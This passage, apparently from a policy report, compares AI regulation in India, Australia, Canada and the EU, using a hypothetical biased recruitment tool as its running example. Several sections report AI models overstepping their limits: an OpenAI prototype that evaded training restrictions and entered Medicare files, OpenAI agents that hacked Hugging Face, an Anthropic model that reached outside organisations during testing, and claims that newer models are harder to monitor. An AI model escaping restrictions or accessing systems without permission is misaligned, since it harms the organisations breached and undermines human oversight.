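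South Korea's Act fits the regulator-led model less neatly because the science ministry enforces it across all sectors, but existing regulators still matter greatly. The privacy regulator stopped new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025, almost a year before the Act took effect. Privacy and media regulators are also preparing their own guidance on AI (DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*). In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, four in five of the bodies that govern general-purpose AI likewise had mandates older than the technology.

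The arrangement creates the overlaps that British ministers feared. The science ministry enforces the Act, but a drug company that uses AI to predict whether a compound is toxic may also need to know the positions of the health ministry and the medicines regulator. The business federation has asked for a single office where companies can check both bodies' positions. Britain has the same problem without an AI law, for example between its data protection and equality regulators, so a central enforcer adds to an existing need for coordination.

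Neither country has had sector regulators enforce binding principles on companies, which would be the best test of the British model. Japan kept the sector regulators but did not bind companies, while South Korea bound companies but gave the main enforcement role to one ministry. South Korea's experience supports one British argument, that legislation is slow, because companies are still waiting for some of the details two years after the National Assembly passed the Act. But the delay came partly from the government's decision to put industry first, and the Act already lets the ministry suspend dangerous services, a power that no British regulator has for AI in general.

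## India, Australia and Canada: binding rules considered and set aside

Japan and South Korea enacted AI laws in 2025. In the same year, Canada's AI bill lapsed, India concluded that it did not need an AI law, and Australia put its plans for compulsory rules on hold. All three left AI mainly to existing laws and regulators, much as Britain does. Relying on existing law is more plausible in these countries because they have common-law systems, where judges can extend old duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, to new technology without new legislation. All three are also federations, and a single AI law is harder to write when the national parliament shares power with states or provinces.

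India and Australia have since changed course. By December 2026, India's government was preparing to consult on an AI law, and Australia's government had announced a regulator for frontier AI developers.

### India: an advisory that lasted two weeks

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Indian prime minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. It replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior IT minister, said the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March, weeks before a general election, the IT ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indians any "under-tested" or unreliable AI model. The ministry also told them to report on their compliance within 15 days.

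Every large language model makes mistakes, so the advisory could have applied to all of them. The ministry did not explain how much testing was enough or how a company should apply for permission. Technology founders objected, and Chandrasekhar said within days that start-ups were exempt. On 15 March the ministry issued a new version without the permission requirement, but still told companies to warn users that a model might be unreliable.

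Lawyers doubted that the ministry had the power to require permission. But platforms could not safely ignore the demand, because breaking the ministry's rules can lose them "safe harbour", the legal immunity they rely on for what their users post. The episode showed the drawbacks of regulating by official letter. Companies had no statute to consult, and the ministry had no settled procedure for deciding what to ask of them.

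### Seven principles from the central bank

India's next attempt began with its banking regulator, the Reserve Bank of India. In August 2025 a committee appointed by the bank published a framework for the responsible and ethical use of AI in finance, known as FREE-AI. It has seven principles, which the committee called sutras: trust, putting people first, innovation over restraint, fairness, accountability, systems that people can understand, and safety together with resilience and sustainability.

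The third principle, which has no equivalent among Britain's five, means that a bank should prefer responsible innovation to caution when other considerations are equal. The committee applied the same idea to enforcement, suggesting that supervisors be lenient about a first mistake if the bank had proper safeguards and corrected the fault. For example, a bank whose lending software wrongly refused a group of customers would get time to find the cause before it faced a penalty. This may encourage banks to report errors, but it does little for the customers already refused.

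In November 2025 India's IT ministry published AI Governance Guidelines for the whole economy, adopting the Reserve Bank committee's seven principles. Britain's principles came from central government, whereas India extended one sector's principles to all the others. Banks could move easily from one text to the other, but hospitals and schools received principles designed for finance and might have no regulator as capable as the Reserve Bank to interpret them.

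The ministry decided that India did not need a separate AI law yet, because existing laws could deal with most of the risks. It proposed a group to coordinate ministries and regulators, an expert committee to advise that group, and a national database of AI incidents. It also listed gaps for the government to examine, such as whether a chatbot that writes its own answers counts as an "intermediary", the legal category that safe harbour protects. Britain gave much the same work to its central functions.

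### Binding rules for synthetic content

India's government did make binding rules for one problem, realistic fakes. In February 2026 it amended rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000, without needing a new statute. Platforms must remove AI-generated or altered content within three hours of an order from a court or a competent authority, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The previous limit was 36 hours. The rules cover sound and images that seem authentic, but exclude routine editing, changes that make content more accessible, and educational or design work done in good faith.

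Fake sexual images need to be removed quickly because people copy them within hours. But a three-hour deadline leaves a platform almost no time to question an order. If an official wrongly identifies a real recording of a politician as a fake, the platform has good reason to delete it before disputing the order. The government has since proposed requiring labels that stay visible for as long as the content is on screen.

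Like Britain's AI minister, the Indian government was closing gaps one harm at a time. In both countries, this approach depends on politicians noticing each harm, and they are much less likely to notice biased recruitment software than fake videos of themselves.

### India reconsiders

Within months of publishing the guidelines, the government began to doubt that existing law was enough. In April 2026, a new coordinating body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to argue for a unified legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). On 3 July, S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's most senior official, said that existing rules had dealt with the early problems but that it was probably time to consider separate legislation.

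Later that month officials were reviewing safe harbour and the liability of AI firms. Business Standard's *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!* (2026) reported that the new law might include a broad risk framework binding any company that launches an AI service in India. Such a framework would bring back some of the control the ministry tried to impose in March 2024, this time with Parliament's authority.

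India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 8 October that a consultation paper would appear within a month. On 23 October he said AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The paper had not appeared by 6 December, when the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)).

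What an Indian AI law would contain is also undecided. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) argues that India should borrow the EU's method of sorting AI by risk, learn from Europe's mistakes, and hold the state to the same standard as business. Holding the state to that standard would be the biggest change, because India's 2023 data protection law lets the government exempt its own agencies, and the rules on synthetic content give officials more power without placing comparable duties on them.

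### Australia: ten guardrails and three ways to enforce them

Australia's proposal was more detailed than anything India had considered. In September 2024 Ed Husic, then industry minister, published a plan for ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. Companies would have had to manage risks, check their data, test and monitor their systems, let a person intervene, tell people when AI affected them, and let them challenge the results. They would also have had to keep records, share information along the supply chain, and show through an assessment that they complied. The plan treated advanced general-purpose models as high-risk whatever their use.

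Alongside the plan, the government issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with nearly the same ten points, so that companies could start early. Consultation on the mandatory version lasted four weeks, until 4 October (Australian Government, 2024).

Unlike the British principles, the guardrails would probably have bound the supermarket in the earlier recruitment software case, as well as the software vendor and the developer of the underlying model.

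Husic offered three ways to write the guardrails into law. Parliament could amend the existing laws for each sector, pass a framework act giving existing regulators common definitions and duties, or pass a single AI act. Under either of the first two, sector regulators would have enforced binding AI rules. This would have tested the British design in a way that Japan and South Korea did not.

### Why Australia stopped

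Labor won the May 2025 election, but Husic lost his place in the cabinet and Tim Ayres replaced him as industry minister. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until ministers had reviewed existing law for gaps. It argued that AI-specific rules should be a last resort and estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over ten years.

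On 2 December 2025 the Australian government published its National AI Plan and paused work on mandatory guardrails. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that the pause gave business what it wanted, although the plan also responded to unions' demands that workers be central to the introduction of AI.

The plan closely resembled the British model. Regulators and agencies would "retain responsibility" for AI harms in their own fields, and a new safety institute would test models and advise those bodies (Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*). Ministers did not create a legal duty to consider common principles.

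Some reviews of existing law had assumed that the guardrails were coming. TGA's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), published by the medicines regulator in July, concluded that existing frameworks already covered many of the issues and that the health department's own legislation probably needed only minor changes. It suggested that economy-wide rules such as the guardrails might help fill the remaining gaps. Five months later the government shelved the guardrails, and the National AI Plan returned responsibility for filling the gaps to the bodies that had identified them.

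### Rules for government agencies

Since March 2022, New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, has required its agencies to assess their AI projects against a common framework that covers community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, and accountability. For example, if a housing department wants software to decide which repairs are urgent, its staff must record who could suffer if the software is wrong and how they will reduce that risk. The riskiest projects go to a review committee.

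The framework binds officials but not private landlords, and it gives tenants no new rights. It still helps where the regulator-led model is weak, since sector regulators often have little authority over other parts of the state.

The federal government has its own reason to want something similar. Between 2015 and 2019, under its "Robodebt" scheme, it used averaged incomes to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme was unlawful and relied on simple arithmetic, yet it took years to stop. In 2023 a royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. In July 2026 the Australian Government listed such a framework for federal agencies among its AI safety priorities and assigned it to the attorney-general.

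### The Medicare breach

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, began to move away from the National AI Plan in July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, he acknowledged that the government had so far responded "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". He announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with a bill due in early 2027, and an Office of AI in his department to coordinate the work. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called this a significant change of policy.

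At that stage the standards mostly covered infrastructure and copyright. Large data centres would have to pay for new power supplies and limit their water use, and companies would have to give artists control over the use of their work to train AI. According to *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026), the government also proposed safety conditions for frontier AI training in September, including incident reporting. A government can impose conditions on a data centre more easily than on a foreign chatbot, because the data centre's operator needs local land and electricity.

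That same month, OpenAI told the government about a breach that had happened three months earlier, in June. A prototype OpenAI model had evaded its restrictions during training and entered a section of a health statistics website that held private files. The website belongs to Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI sent its warning to a general email inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the effect on government systems was minor but the delay was unacceptable.

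On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six standards. Companies would have to keep systems secure throughout development and use, identify and reduce major risks, report incidents to the government, allow independent assessment of their models, publish their safety frameworks, and adapt as standards change. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026).

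White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would work with the safety institute and could impose large penalties. Australia would therefore separate testing from enforcement but, unlike Britain, would give the regulator power to act on the findings.

Ministers are also considering making it a crime for a company's model to cause serious harm if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, told Dynamic Business (*Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*) that civil penalties would be more useful. He compared them with workplace safety law, in which unreasonable conduct brings a civil penalty and reckless conduct can bring criminal charges. Michael Duffy, an academic at Monash University, warned that it would be hard to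 prove fault or show that a company could have foreseen the harm. Developers cannot fully predict what their models will do, so a court would have to decide which harms a careful company should have foreseen.

### What the new Australian rules would cover

Albanese called Australia a "first mover", but the EU's AI Act already imposes similar duties on the developers of the most capable models. Such duties are rare elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that, as of July 2026, none outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

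Australia, like Britain, would have difficulty regulating companies based abroad. The standards would apply to frontier companies operating in Australia. OpenAI, which sells services there and is helping to build a large data centre near Sydney, would have much more to lose by ignoring them than a developer that only publishes a model for others to download. Anna-Maria Arabia, head of a new advisory council on AI strategy, argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia attracted the computing used to train frontier models.

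Schwab and colleagues also discuss an objection by Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, who thinks countries without a frontier developer should focus on how people use AI instead of how companies build it. Australia's new standards do nearly the opposite. They would make developers report a breach like the one at Medicare, which is valuable, but they do not restore the 2024 guardrails for high-risk uses, so a bank's lending software or a supermarket's recruitment tool would remain under existing law.

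That law will become slightly stronger from 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies any use of software to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Neely notes that the duty still applies when a person reviews the software's output. In Britain and South Korea, by contrast, human involvement can take a decision outside the stricter rules.

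### Canada: a bill that Parliament never voted down

Canada had proposed a binding law two years before Australia did. In June 2022 its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of a larger privacy bill. Companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased results, monitor their safeguards and publish a plain description of each system. The most serious offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

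The bill left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, so Parliament had to consider large penalties without knowing which companies might face them. Critics also objected that the commissioner enforcing the law would work inside the department that promotes the industry. In late 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed seven kinds of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, and added duties for general-purpose AI. These amendments substantially changed the bill, which a committee was then examining.

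It was still doing so on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and Parliament's session ended. Bills that have not passed lapse when a session ends. Drafting problems had delayed AIDA, but a leadership crisis unrelated to AI caused it to lapse.

Canada still has a voluntary code, introduced in September 2023, that asks developers and managers of advanced generative AI to commit to six principles: accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight, and validity and robustness. The code was meant to apply until AIDA took effect, but it has become a long-term arrangement by default. Signatories face no penalty for breaking their commitments.

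### "AI for All"

Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau, appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, in May 2025. Solomon soon said that the government would not reintroduce the old bill in full and would focus more on AI's economic benefits.

The resulting strategy, "AI for All", appeared on 4 June 2026 after months of delay. According to *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026), it includes C$2.3 billion in spending but little about promised changes to privacy rules. Its main themes are jobs, wider use of AI and sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (Baxter, 2026) also lists education and a promise to protect workers and children from harm.

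In *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, Ha (2026) found little on safety in the strategy. The opposition Conservatives and independent experts said in Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* that the 50-page document was very short on specifics. The strategy was a large change from AIDA, the 2022 proposal under which a biased hiring system could have led to fines. Four years later, the government's main AI policy was to get more employers to use AI.

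Canada still has some binding rules. Since 2019, a federal directive has required departments to complete a questionnaire before they automate decisions about the public. The answers place a system at one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement. Canada's banking regulator has issued guidelines, effective May 2027, on the models that banks and insurers use, including AI. At the provincial level, Quebec regulates fully automated decisions, and since January 2026 Ontario has required employers with at least 25 staff to state in public job advertisements if they use AI to screen applicants.

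The woman whom the supermarket's software rejected would therefore have different protection in each country, and in Canada it would depend on her province.

| | Would she learn that software screened her? | Could she challenge the decision? | Does discrimination law help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | No specific duty to tell her | No specific right | A wage law bars sex discrimination in recruitment, but there is no general equality act |
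| Australia | Only from the company's privacy policy, from 10 December 2026 | No specific right | Yes, including for rules that disadvantage women unintentionally |
| Canada: Ontario | Yes, from the job advertisement, if the employer has 25 or more staff | No specific right | Yes, through the provincial human rights code |
| Canada: Quebec | Yes, if the decision was fully automated | Yes, she can ask for the reasons and put her case to a member of staff | Yes, through the provincial charter |

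AIDA and the Australian guardrails would both have given a rejected job applicant more than Ontario's rule does, but Ontario's rule shows that even a small law can be useful. Adding one sentence to an advertisement costs an employer almost nothing, and it gives the applicant a reason to ask questions she would not otherwise have thought of.

### Borrowing and resemblance

India, Australia and Canada all arrived near the British position, but they probably did not take the basic idea from Britain. Canada's directive and Australia's eight voluntary ethics principles both date from 2019, and an Indian government think tank published seven principles for responsible AI in 2021, two years before the British white paper. The OECD principles also date from 2019, so a common source can explain much of the resemblance.

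In April 2023, India's IT ministry told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate AI. Although this came a week after the British white paper, there is no sign that the white paper influenced the ministry's position. The documented source of India's 2025 principles is the Reserve Bank's committee. When officials began to plan a law in 2026, they were studying the United States, the EU and international forums, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

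Krishnan pointed out that the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation and was now restricting access to some frontier models. So in India, American policy has recently served as an argument for regulating AI.

In Australia, the British comparison comes mainly from outside government. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted that an AI commissioner proposed by the Human Technology Institute, a research centre in Sydney, would do a similar job to Britain's central functions. Albanese's July speech mentioned Britain only to say that Australia had avoided Margaret Thatcher's economic policies. He did say that Australia should learn from other countries, and Australia's safety institute has a formal partnership with Britain's. However, the government retreated from the guardrails after a change of minister, pressure from business and advice from its own economists, and it returned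 to binding rules after a breach of an Australian website.

Of the three countries, Canada shows the clearest foreign influence, which came from Europe. In its 2023 guide to AIDA, the government said the bill would align with the EU's planned AI Act, the OECD principles and the US standards agency's voluntary framework. The 2023 amendments moved the bill closer to the EU act.

The bill failed when Parliament's session ended, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, so the United States did not cause its failure. American policy may help explain why nobody revived it, though. In June 2025 Solomon argued that Canada had to be careful about regulating while neither the United States nor China wanted constraints. Yet the strategy's emphasis on sovereignty is partly a response to dependence on American companies. In July 2026 Solomon explained why Canada needed its own digital alternatives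 (Nichols (2026), in *Q&A*). In September, as several governments responded to AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, he said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on safety (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). The government had not announced a new bill for AI developers by then.

India, Australia and Canada also differed from the United States in diplomacy, signing the February 2025 Paris summit statement that it and Britain refused to sign.

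Britain may now have more to learn from Australia than Australia has from Britain. Australia's six standards cover several gaps, including access to models and compulsory incident reporting, that a House of Commons committee identified eight days after Albanese announced the standards. Albanese plans to introduce a bill in early 2027, while British legislation is on hold until the G20 summit months later.

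## The European Union's binding alternative

Australia, India and Britain are still deciding what the law should require of AI developers. The European Union decided in 2024, when it adopted the AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that break it. The Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds companies directly without any national legislation. People can also rely on it in ordinary national courts, as Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*

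Much of the Act does not apply yet. Its duties for high-risk AI were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them until December 2027 or later.

### What the Act requires

The Act bans a few practices, including using software to infer employees' emotions at work and collecting face pictures in bulk from the internet to build recognition databases. Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material followed on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

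The new bans apply to products made for these purposes, and to a general image generator if people can predictably get such images out of it and its provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The European wording can therefore cover a chatbot like Grok, while it was unclear whether Britain's planned ban on "nudification" tools would.

High-risk uses are legal but regulated. They include software that filters job applications, marks exams or assesses people for credit. AI that performs a safety function in a product such as a medical device is also high-risk if the product already needs an outside safety check.

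A third group of rules concerns transparency. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect, and label realistic fakes. Companies have almost no new duties for most other AI, such as spam filters.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the firms that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The ten thousand chips in the South Korean example would perform that many operations in under 12 days. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which helps when developers find more efficient ways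 to train.

Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The details are in a Code of Practice from July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies may refuse to sign it, as Meta did that month, but they must then find another way to show that they comply.

A company that uses a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models, the limit is €15 million or 3%.

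### Sector regulators enforce it too

The Commission, through its AI Office, has sole authority over general-purpose models. Since the July 2026 amendments, it also supervises most products that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Grok qualifies on both grounds because sister companies develop its model and run the social network X.

National authorities, many of them existing sector regulators, supervise almost everything else. The body that oversees medical devices normally checks the AI in them, and financial supervisors check the software that banks use to assess credit. Ireland assigned the work to 15 existing bodies, including its central bank, its medicines regulator and the Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment complaints.

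The amendments give sector law a larger role. Most AI in machinery will come under the EU's existing machinery law, which the Commission must update with equivalent requirements by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can remove particular AI Act duties where sector law already protects people equally well. The EU is therefore moving towards an approach Australia considered in 2024, in which existing regulators enforce binding AI rules.

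Dividing the work can slow enforcement. If a national authority suspects a breach by a product that the AI Office supervises, it has to ask the Office to act, and the Office can take four months to say whether it will.

### The CV-screening tool in Ireland

Suppose the supermarket from the British example operates in Ireland and uses the same recruitment software. The vendor is the provider, even if it is based outside the EU, and the supermarket is the deployer. The vendor cannot avoid the high-risk rules by claiming that its tool only does clerical work, because the Act does not allow that exception for listed systems that profile people. The table shows what each company will have to do once the rules apply.

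| | Before the tool is used | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Assess the risks, check the training data for bias, write instructions, make human oversight possible, certify the tool and register it in an EU database | Monitor how it performs, correct faults and report serious incidents |
| Supermarket | Appoint people who are able and allowed to overrule the tool | Follow the instructions, tell applicants about the tool, keep its records for at least six months, and stop using it if it appears dangerous |
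| Model developer | Document the model and tell the vendor what it can and cannot do | Keep that information up to date |

The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires that the people overseeing the system have competence, training, authority and support, so the supermarket cannot satisfy its duty by asking a busy recruiter to approve every rejection. The supermarket probably does not have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights, a separate duty that falls mainly on public bodies, banks and insurers. The Commission is consulting on a template for those assessments until January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

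The vendor certifies its own tool before sale, because among the listed uses only biometric systems may need an independent assessor. A careless vendor could certify a biased tool, but the process would leave documents that an inspector could later demand.

The vendor can find the bias against women by comparing scores for male and female applicants. Checking for racial bias requires data about race, which is more sensitive. The British white paper left regulators to settle this conflict between detecting bias and protecting personal data. The July 2026 amendments let both the vendor and the supermarket use such sensitive data to look for bias if no other data would work. They must restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

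If the vendor discovers after launch that the tool discriminates unlawfully, it may have to report this to the authorities, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The national authority responsible for employment AI can investigate both companies. Ireland's equality and data protection bodies keep their own powers, and an equality body can obtain the vendor's documents through the national authority. The British equality regulator can also demand a vendor's documents during a formal inquiry, investigation or assessment.

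The applicant learns that software assessed her and can complain to the authority. The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) also lets her ask the supermarket for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions based on the tool's output, so it should apply even if a recruiter made the final choice. She might learn that the software marked down her career break, which a standard rejection email would not mention. The Act gives her no compensation, so she still needs equality or data protection law for that.

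A vendor that lawfully sells the first copy of its recruitment tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Most recruitment software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives vendors a reason to delay improvements.

### Late standards and disputed costs

National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses affected by the delay to December 2027. The deadline for AI built into regulated products is August 2028.

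The main reason was that technical standards were late. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, and a standard would specify how to measure accuracy and record the result. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding duty. Without one, each company has to work out for itself what is sufficient, much as British banks do with the rules on AI. Many governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

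*Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from the Danish standards body Danish Standards, says work on the standards is continuing. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again, unless the EU amends the Act a second time. The postponement spared companies from guessing, but it was unfair to those that had prepared for the original date.

Estimates of compliance costs vary widely. In 2021 the Commission expected a provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 checking compliance. The underlying study listed the tasks in the draft law, estimated how many hours each would take and multiplied the hours by an hourly wage.

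The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, used figures from the same study and concluded that the Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. It also put the cost to a small firm at up to €400,000. Researchers behind the study objected that the think tank had applied the extra cost to all AI spending, although they expected only 5% to 15% of AI to be high-risk. The €400,000 figure also assumed a firm that had to build a quality management system from nothing.

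Both sets of estimates concern a draft, and neither measures what companies have spent. In the July 2026 amendments, EU legislators acknowledged that the burden was "heavier than expected" but did not quantify it. Many of the largest costs are still to come because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

### The first use of powers over general-purpose models

The AI Office has moved faster on general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce the rules for these models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cyber security, safety and copyright.

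That summer, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

The Commission's panel of scientific experts held a special meeting about such incidents on 9 October (European Commission's *AI scientific panel*). In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

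On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act may not cover the two incidents because both happened during tests. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that their models were in a laboratory and that an accidental escape does not turn an experiment into a real-world test. However, the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that arise from development as well as use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure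 of risk assessment during internal research.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. If it does not, the EU shares one of the gaps that a House of Commons committee found in Britain, where no rules control how developers use models before release.

A formal investigation would take time. The procedure, in force since 10 August, covers how a provider must give access to its model, how the Commission appoints outside experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

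The AI Office also has few specialists for this work. Before its full powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify how much computation a company used and the results of its safety tests.

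### Whether the Act changes products elsewhere

Foreign companies must follow the Act when they sell in the EU. Under the Brussels effect, they would offer the same compliant product everywhere. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists five conditions for this. The EU's market must be too valuable to leave, its regulators must be capable, and its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must not greatly reduce demand for the product, and a separate version for Europe must be impractical or too expensive.

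Scholars disagree most about the last condition. Schwab and colleagues summarise a 2026 argument by Christoph that compares the AI Act with the EU's data protection law. To comply with the data protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed personal data, and then had little reason to run a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same trained model everywhere and write full risk assessments only for Europe, at a small cost compared with building the model.

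Iradukunda (2025), also summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues instead that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and adapting a model for each market would be too expensive.

The two arguments partly concern different products. Christoph accepts that frontier models may be an exception, provided the EU specifies its requirements early enough to affect how companies build them. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon would gain little by training a second model to answer them. Better security against theft also protects a model in every market. But a company can easily add a filter, a warning or an incident report only for European customers.

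Even for frontier models, the EU's influence is hard to isolate. Many developers had already promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and California now requires large developers to do so. A company can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, released in 2024, excluded companies based in the EU, although Meta's complaints about European rules at the time were mainly about data protection.

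Most of the European requirements for the recruitment tool concern documents, staff and monitoring, and these would not help an applicant in Manchester. She could benefit if the vendor sold only one version of the tool and removed its penalty for career breaks, a change that nobody in Britain would have required.

Vietnam and South Korea have borrowed from the Act, which shows that laws can spread even where products do not. Almada expects limits to this, because some countries lack the expertise to apply such detailed rules and others want to write their own. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that governments facing such an uncertain technology are more likely to watch one another and borrow selectively, with the EU learning from others as well as influencing them. That fits the evidence since 2025 better than the idea of a single European standard. South Korea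 adopted the Act's categories but not its bans, and the EU has had to revise the timetable it once offered as a model.

### What each system does better

A vendor of recruitment software can find out from the Act that its product is high-risk and what it must do. In Britain the same vendor has to work out its duties from data protection and equality law. The EU therefore offers more certainty about who is responsible, but it has undermined this by changing the dates and failing to deliver the standards on time.

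Britain can act sooner than the EU where an existing law fits, as Ofcom did over Grok. Employers will not have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules until more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Britain loses this advantage where no existing law fits. Its bill for frontier developers, for example, is still unwritten.

The EU has much more power over developers than Britain's institute does. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale and fine the company, while the institute relies on developers' cooperation before release. However, the institute has a stronger record of testing, and a regulator with the EU's powers still needs people who can tell whether a company's answers are true.

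The Act entitles the applicant to an explanation and allows a regulator to inspect the vendor. Both will probably have to wait until December 2027, when the rules that classify the hiring tool as high-risk begin to apply. Until then, an applicant rejected in Dublin relies on equality and data protection law, as she would in London. Her main advantage over a London applicant is that EU data protection law still lets employers leave such decisions entirely to software only in limited circumstances. Britain relaxed that restriction in 2025.

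## Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates: choices in other regions

Brazil's Senate has approved an AI bill under which existing regulators would enforce binding rules, much as Ireland's will under the EU AI Act. Lawmakers in Kenya and Nigeria drafted bills that put a single body in charge. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has no general AI law, and its financial and data protection regulators apply their existing powers. These countries are a harder test of the regulator-led model than Canada or Japan, because three of the four have much less money for capable regulators.

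| | Regulators most involved with AI | Main AI text | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Data protection authority (ANPD), central bank, health regulator (Anvisa) | Bill 2338/2023 | The Senate passed it in December 2024; the lower house postponed its vote in 2026 until after the October elections |
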